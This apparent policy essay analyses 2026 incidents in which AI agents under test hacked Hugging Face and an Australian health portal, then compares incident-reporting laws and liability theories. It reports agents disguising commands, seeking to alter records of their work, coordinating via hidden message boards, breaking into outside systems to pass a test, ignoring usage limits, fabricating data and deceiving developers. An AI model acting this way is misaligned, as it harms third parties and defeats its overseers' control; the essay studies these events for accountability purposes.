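In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the training pause. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to train it further.

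Anthropic also slowed down. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining for its new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incident.

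In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can still stop without such a pledge, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to if it continues.

### Checks from outside

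Outsiders had some access before the July attack. Between March and June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge. The message board in July was similar enough to make the warning look well founded. METR could publish its concern, but it had no authority over the tests.

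Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer while it builds a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them on 12 September and committed Anthropic to using them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could watch a test in progress, which METR's investigators could not do because they arrived more than two weeks after the attack. Their usefulness depends on what they may see, whether the company can edit their findings, and who can end the arrangement.

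On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding, so a company that ignores it may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty under the accord itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

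State laws can make outside checks compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, and California's governor has signed SB 813, on independent assessment of AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. An injured party can ordinarily still sue a company that has passed an audit, unless a statute creates a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it has met stated conditions. An annual audit can check whether a company has rules for stopping a test and follows them, but it is too infrequent to catch an attack that lasts three days.

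### Whether a company in a race can police itself

A developer that stops a test loses time, and its competitors may not stop theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let this affect their rules. Anthropic tied pausing to its lead over competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Even with those conditions, the least careful company could influence the others' standards.

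OpenAI has since made much the same point about itself, saying that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding an agreed level of capability, but leaves open who would enforce them.

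The pauses are evidence that a company can restrain itself despite competition. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch. But most of its pauses followed incidents, and the company had passed up chances to act in May and June, when it would have had to give up less.

Defenders of internal control can reply that only insiders see a system early enough. An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board in May, when nobody outside could have known about it. More recently, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their companies can safely release some models, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios. A regulator that waited for a release would learn of such doubts too late.

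But early knowledge did not prevent the July attack. Staff who see a problem must also be able to raise it and get a response. Zvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on major launches, resigned in protest and said that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has tested that claim.

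Insiders have an advantage because of their access, which a developer can also give to people it does not employ. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations its own staff in contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. Such examiners would need technical help from the developer and could still make the same mistake the on-call staff made in June. But they would have less to lose than employees by stopping a test, if the law gave them the power to do so.

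## Reporting incidents to authorities and to those harmed

Until developers let in outside examiners, a government usually learns of an incident because the developer reports it or the victim notices. Hugging Face noticed within days, but the Australian government did not learn of an intrusion into one of its websites for almost three months, until OpenAI emailed it. California, New York and the European Union have each written rules requiring developers to report some incidents, but their definitions of an incident leave out much of what happened in 2026.

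### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not they sell the result. *SB 53* recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
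- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50 and requires the harm to come from a single incident. An incident that kills or injures nobody and causes no damage on that scale can be reportable only under the deception clause.

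A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the reporting section on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislature evidently expected some incidents to happen before release. The public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

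The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident, given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk identically.

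The main difference is that developers will have to report faster, within 72 hours, though the 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Three days is a short time to investigate a complicated intrusion, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a developer may amend its report as it learns more.

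Reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. A new office there will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk, and will publish annual AI safety reports from 2028, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and adds that private parties cannot sue under the Act.

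New York nearly adopted a broader definition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A regulator would not have needed to show that the model had deceived anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

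### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

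- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm to property has to be serious, but there is no billion-dollar minimum.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for this reporting. A developer has two days to report a model's involvement in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. The period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement or has good reason to suspect it. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, so it is the closest match in any of these rules to the incidents of 2026.

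Neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish the reports, and the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information in them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act, whereas a company that departs from the Code loses a convenient way to show that it has complied with the Act.

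The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but the Code commits its signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to its internal research model, while the Commission could point to the Code and to the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, in the July attack.

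### The rules applied to Hugging Face and Medicare

The table applies each rule to the two cases. Deadlines are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and from 12 August, by which OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion. The assessments are interpretations of the rules, and no court has ruled on them.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
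|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Disputed. Nobody died or was injured, so the case depends on deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Report due by 4 August if it qualified. | Very unlikely. No death, injury or catastrophic damage, and no known deception of OpenAI. Report due by 27 August if it qualified. |
| RAISE Act (not in force until 1 January 2027) | No duty in 2026. The same dispute would arise under its definition, with a deadline of 23 July. | No duty in 2026, and very unlikely to qualify. The deadline would have been 15 August. |
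| EU AI Act (in force, with fines only from 2 August 2026) | Doubtful. The harm would have to count as serious, and the exclusion for testing may apply. | Doubtful for the same reasons, and the harm fell outside the EU. |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Code covers the model. Report due by 25 July. | Uncertain. The agent reached no known personal data, and the EU may lack jurisdiction. Report due by 17 August if it qualified. |

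California officials thought that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI examined the question under the laws of California, New York and Illinois and considers the answer far from clear.

Snow's view matters because his office receives the reports, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their accounts. Those accounts described agents that disguised their commands and looked for ways to alter the record of their work, which could well count as deceiving the developer. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. The condition of catastrophic risk is harder to judge. Hundreds of agents took control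 of another company's servers, which suggests that they could do far more damage elsewhere. But they were trying to pass a test, and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

The model's internal status probably makes no difference under SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

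In practice, the developer makes the first decision about whether a case qualifies. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff triage and investigate an incident, then analyse whether any law requires a report. If the developer decides not to report a borderline case, the regulator may not learn of it and so cannot dispute the decision.

OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack and doesn't depend on deaths. But a duty to monitor would help the authorities only if developers also had to report what they found.

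Under all three sets of rules, reports go to authorities, and none requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent has broken into its systems. Ordinary data-breach laws generally do not fill this gap, because they make the organisation that holds the personal data responsible for warning the people affected. After an agent's intrusion, that organisation is the victim, and it may not yet know about the break-in.

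### How OpenAI notified Australia

The Medicare case shows what can happen without such a duty. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra) and retrieved public and non-public data. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but the Australian government's documents support the June date. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

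Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the notification from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am in Canberra, the team emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public. The team wrote that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

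Agency staff found OpenAI's email the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the next day in New York.

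OpenAI therefore took 55 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, because by then the company had a record of what its agent had done. The Australian government lost further time after receiving the email, and it had also failed to detect the intrusion. Albanese said an investigation would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also objected to how OpenAI gave notice. An email to a public inbox about a "security vulnerability" looks much like a tip from an independent researcher, but OpenAI's own system had already exploited the flaw.

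OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. Asked why nobody had contacted a minister, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify an affected party even before it fully understood an incident.

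Kwon told the committee that the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He credited real-time monitoring, which sets off an alarm when a model in training misuses the internet. This is only one case, but it suggests that much of the Medicare delay was avoidable. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. Australia had no dedicated AI safety statute at the time, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027.

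### OpenAI's disclosure framework

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had published its own disclosure rules, which came out of an earlier dispute. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German site for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. The company replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The episode would also have been hard to classify under the EU Code because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework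 within weeks* points out, a wiki full of agents' posts is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. An incident can qualify without causing injury or damage, so the framework covers much more than the statutes do.

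Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It sets no fixed timetable for larger investigations. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues disagree (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

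The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. The slow track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been put on it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A developer can reasonably take a long time to investigate before publishing a full report, but a company whose passwords an agent has stolen needs to change them that day, even if the developer doesn't yet know why the agent took them. The framework lets OpenAI issue an early notice, and Kwon's later promise goes further, but neither gives the affected company a right to be told.

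OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, a model searched GitHub for access keys that people had exposed by mistake, then fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it.

The Medicare intrusion was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI had good reason to wait, because Australian staff had confirmed the flaw only the day before and publishing the details could have helped other intruders. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI has less excuse in other cases. CNA reports that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of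 software packages, only after others had made them public.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide disclosure standards exist. OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and it faces no penalty under the framework for missing one of its own deadlines.

### Reports as evidence against the company

A developer's lawyers have reason to resist broader reporting because an honest report can become evidence in a lawsuit. California's suit relies on OpenAI's own admission of at least 80 losses of control, Mint reports. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If candour makes a company easier to sue, its competitors may search their logs less thoroughly, write less down, and decide that borderline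 incidents fall below the legal threshold.

The objection is serious, but it overstates how much a company can protect itself by keeping quiet. Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI did, and the researchers who exposed the wiki episode reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. California's Attorney General, who issued an investigative subpoena in September, could have demanded much of the information anyway. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

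Concealing an incident has its own legal risks. In 2022, a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach.

SB 53 protects reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but it does much less to keep them out of court. The reporting section doesn't prevent the state from using a report in a case against the company that filed it. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may also pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies.

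### What confidential reporting protects in aviation

US aviation has long faced the same conflict. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

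A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will generally waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. It can still put the violation on their record.

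None of this prevents legal action over the event itself. The FAA can build its case from radar data or a witness, and injured passengers can sue the airline. Accidents fall under a separate system that requires the operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. US law bars the Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages, but claimants can generally use the facts its investigators collect.

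For AI developers, the most useful feature may be the protection for individuals. With similar protection, an OpenAI engineer who saw the message board in May could have reported it to a neutral body without first persuading a manager that it mattered. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report to the authorities, but the routine duty to report falls on the company, and companies need different treatment. Under another programme, airlines can avoid a civil penalty by disclosing their own violations to the FAA, but only if the violation was inadvertent and they stop it at once and fix it satisfactorily. A similar rule for developers would reward prompt reporting without excusing a company that left the fault in place.

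The anonymity of aviation incident reports would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report of two planes passing too close near a runway is useful without their names. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and readers would immediately recognize OpenAI in a report of 700 agents attacking a site that hosts datasets. California's annual summary will have the same problem, and officials may have to remove the details that would make it useful to other developers.

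Aviation's division between near misses and accidents is easier to apply to AI. The notes that agents left one another in May and the probing of OpenAI's internal network in June could be reported confidentially, since neither had yet harmed an outsider. The intrusions into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would fall under compulsory reporting. A confidential report about the earlier events would not stop either victim from using OpenAI's logs in court.

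## Whether a developer answers for an act nobody ordered

A court may be able to learn from OpenAI's logs what its agents did at Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI is accountable for it. Nobody at the company told the agents to break in. Philosophers discussed this problem long before it reached the courts, and the best-known argument is that nobody is responsible for some of the harm machines do.

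### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for certain harms caused by machines that learn. His argument has three main premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, so they lack that control.
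3. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The first premise fits how people treat ordinary machines. The maker's instructions describe what the machine will do, and a person who operates it as instructed takes control of it. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine disrupts this division because nobody can list everything it will do.

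Matthias gives several reasons for the second premise. People can't tell what a neural network has learned by reading its weights, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, mistakes are a normal part of learning. Some machines also work too fast for a person to supervise. He imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The lift had adjusted its own program since installation, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

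Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. OpenAI's training runs in May fit that description better than the July evaluation does, since an evaluation normally measures a model whose weights are fixed. But the weights are hard to interpret in both cases, and the July agents changed their behaviour in response to one another's messages.

### Replies to the argument

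People control the choice to build and run an unpredictable system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but could have decided not to drive. On this view, the first premise is too strict, because control over an earlier decision can be enough. Ayres and Balkin (2024) accordingly argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should regulate, among other things, the choice to use AI at all.

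Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the wait. The distinction may affect how much blame the manufacturer deserves. It matters less for compensation, because a claimant can rely on the careless decision if it led to the harm.

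The second premise can also be disputed, because people can be responsible for harm they could not predict in detail. Someone who stores petrol next to a stove can be to blame for a fire without knowing which day it would start. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but blame doesn't usually depend on certainty. By July, OpenAI had already seen its agents get online without permission.

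People who can watch a system and switch it off have some control over it, even if they cannot predict what it will do next. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have stopped the test after the monitoring alert on 27 June.

The third premise is strongest for Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Refusing to use the program could lead to deaths. But society's general need for learning machines doesn't mean it needed a hacking test with shared credentials and missing safeguards.

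Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the developer is exempt from paying. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but legal liability doesn't always require blame. He notes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A legislature could instead make the developer bear that cost and explain what happened.

A narrower gap remains, because a developer can take every reasonable precaution and its system can still cause a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's claim as being that people become less responsible as their control declines. That is more plausible than saying they have no responsibility at all, but it poorly describes OpenAI's position after the June warnings.

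### Employees and AI agents

Similar reasoning has influenced lawyers. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) says many scholars think that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules, and calls this attitude "technological exceptionalism". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, disputes part of this view in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). She says that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the data inside the system.

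The law, however, distinguishes sharply between an AI agent and an employee. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, a July 2026 opinion article, Weil imagines an OpenAI employee who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. OpenAI would be vicariously liable under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully.

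The rule doesn't extend to an AI agent because it makes an employer liable only when an employee commits a wrong. An AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a legal wrong. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI or its human staff were at fault, which Weil thinks could be quite difficult.

Calling the system an "agent" doesn't change this. *AI agent agency* explains that a legal agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Software can act on instructions, but the law does not treat it as able to agree to anything.

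A company that is vicariously liable for its staff but not for its software could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, although the victim's loss would be the same. Lim and Morgan (2024) argue in *Tort Law and AI* that the law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one. They propose a statute that would make businesses vicariously liable for their AI systems. The argument for equal treatment is strong, but it doesn't settle which acts the business should answer for.

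Weil considers how employment law would treat an act nobody ordered if AI systems had legal duties. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. By analogy, a developer would be liable for a system that broke the law while pursuing its assigned task, but probably not for one that pursued an unintended goal it had acquired in training. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face attack under this test, because the models were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had told them to seek.

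METR later found that some agents put their own exercise at risk to help the others. This makes the case against OpenAI slightly harder, since OpenAI could compare those agents to a bouncer who leaves his post. Hugging Face could reply that the whole group was still trying to pass OpenAI's exercises.

More seriously, the test would excuse the developer when a model has goals of its own, which may be the most dangerous case. The bouncer's grudge came from outside his job, but a model acquires its goals during training, which the developer designs and carries out. This is a good reason not to copy the employment rule exactly. Weil himself prefers strict liability for the most advanced AI.

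Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also sees significant problems with vicarious liability and would rather adapt negligence law. One difficulty is deciding what counts as careless conduct by an AI system. A court can compare a driver with a reasonable driver, but it has no obvious comparison for a system that outperforms experts at one task and fails at an easy one. The difficulty is smaller for a break-in, which would be wrongful however skilled the intruder was.

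### Judging AI by objective standards

Some legal rules depend on what a defendant intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could escape these rules by using programs that have no intentions in the human sense. They propose applying objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind.

The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could require the people who design, maintain and use the program to meet a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care, whatever they intended. There are precedents for both. The law already treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from their actions. In Connecticut, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of the agents' actions.

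Ayres and Balkin add that people generally shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A company that uses AI for work requiring the highest standard of care towards a client must still meet that standard.

Ayres and Balkin base their justification on why some laws examine a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecution for online threats requires proof that the speaker had some understanding of their threatening effect. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might silence people who had done nothing wrong. A program has no political liberty to protect and does not fear prosecution, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

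But the defendant would still be a person or a company, and a lower threshold for liability could deter developers from useful work such as security testing. Courts are also unlikely to apply a reasonable-care standard under a statute that expressly requires intent, so parts of the proposal would need legislation.

Ayres and Balkin limited their claim about intentions to the AI agents of 2024. Since then, METR has found agents that knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) develops factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional, drawing on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates an AI system's legal status from the question of who should answer for its conduct. A court could call a model's intrusion deliberate and attribute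 it to a company without deciding whether the model has a mind or rights.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP he doubted courts were ready to find such a mental state in anything that isn't human (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026).

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

In the same article, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, asked whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" is enough to end the liability question. California had already passed a law on this point. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

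The section came from Assembly Bill 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Its sponsor, Maggy Krell, was thinking of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the wording covers any AI system that acts with some degree of autonomy. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, before any of the incidents described above.

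Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section removes one argument but expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The table uses the invented case of the deleted hotel database to show the difference between the barred argument and the permitted evidence, assuming that the hotel company sues the developer for negligence under California law.

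| The developer's argument | Does section 1714.46 bar it? |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the database on its own initiative, so the developer is not liable | Yes |
| The database was already failing and would have been lost anyway | No, this concerns causation |
| Nobody could have expected an agent to delete another company's records | No, this concerns foreseeability |
| The travel agency asked for fuller access and forgot about it | No, this concerns the agency's share of the fault |
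| The developer took reasonable care | No, this denies that the developer was negligent |

The hotel company would still have to prove every part of its claim, including that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. The section creates no new ground for suing and does not presume that the developer was at fault. The California Legislature (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that existing law already made people responsible for injuries they caused by failing to manage their property with ordinary care. A claimant could apply that duty to a company running an AI system without showing that the system had done anything legally wrong.

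The first and third arguments in the table may rely on much of the same evidence. A developer might show that its agent behaved in a way no earlier model had, then argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The section bars the developer from using the agent's independence as an excuse in itself, but allows it as part of the facts. Matthias's conclusion is therefore no defence in California, but a developer can still use his point about prediction as evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how much of the old defence developers can revive this way.

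A lawsuit against OpenAI shows another limit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued over the Hugging Face attack in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the systems or caused the access. Barring the autonomy defence doesn't prove what OpenAI knew, and the section doesn't attribute an agent's knowledge to its developer.

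LASST's position also differs from Hugging Face's because the agents did not attack LASST. The nonprofit says it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. Section 1714.46 would not prevent OpenAI from disputing whether its agents caused that harm. OpenAI told WIRED that the suit is "completely without merit".

The change may be modest in practice, because the Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for itself without any such statute. Still, under the section, California claimants do not have to argue over whether an AI system can take the blame, and can concentrate on what the company did.

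### Making the AI system itself liable

The obstacle to vicarious liability would disappear if AI systems had legal duties of their own. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that an agent's behaviour can truly be a legal wrong only if the agent had a duty to breach. It favours real duties over a legal fiction that treats AI conduct as human conduct, because the fiction may lead courts to overlook important differences between the two. Real duties could also guide training. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing agents to obey human laws.

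An AI system could have duties without the rights of a legal person. Full personhood would also let it own property and be sued in its own name. If it had money or insurance, a victim could collect from it directly. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) considers AI systems that manage businesses and says personhood would depend on both technical and legal preconditions. Rhee also wants to keep owners exposed to claims from outsiders, which would give them a reason to monitor the system.

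Shutting down an AI system would do more good than suing it when nobody can find its owner, even though that is where legal personhood looks most useful. An ownerless system would probably have no money, so a victim who won a case against it might collect nothing. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, and two colleagues compare AI systems to canines according to how dangerous and how domesticated they are. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he explains that someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* adds that medieval English law dealt with wolves by eliminating them.

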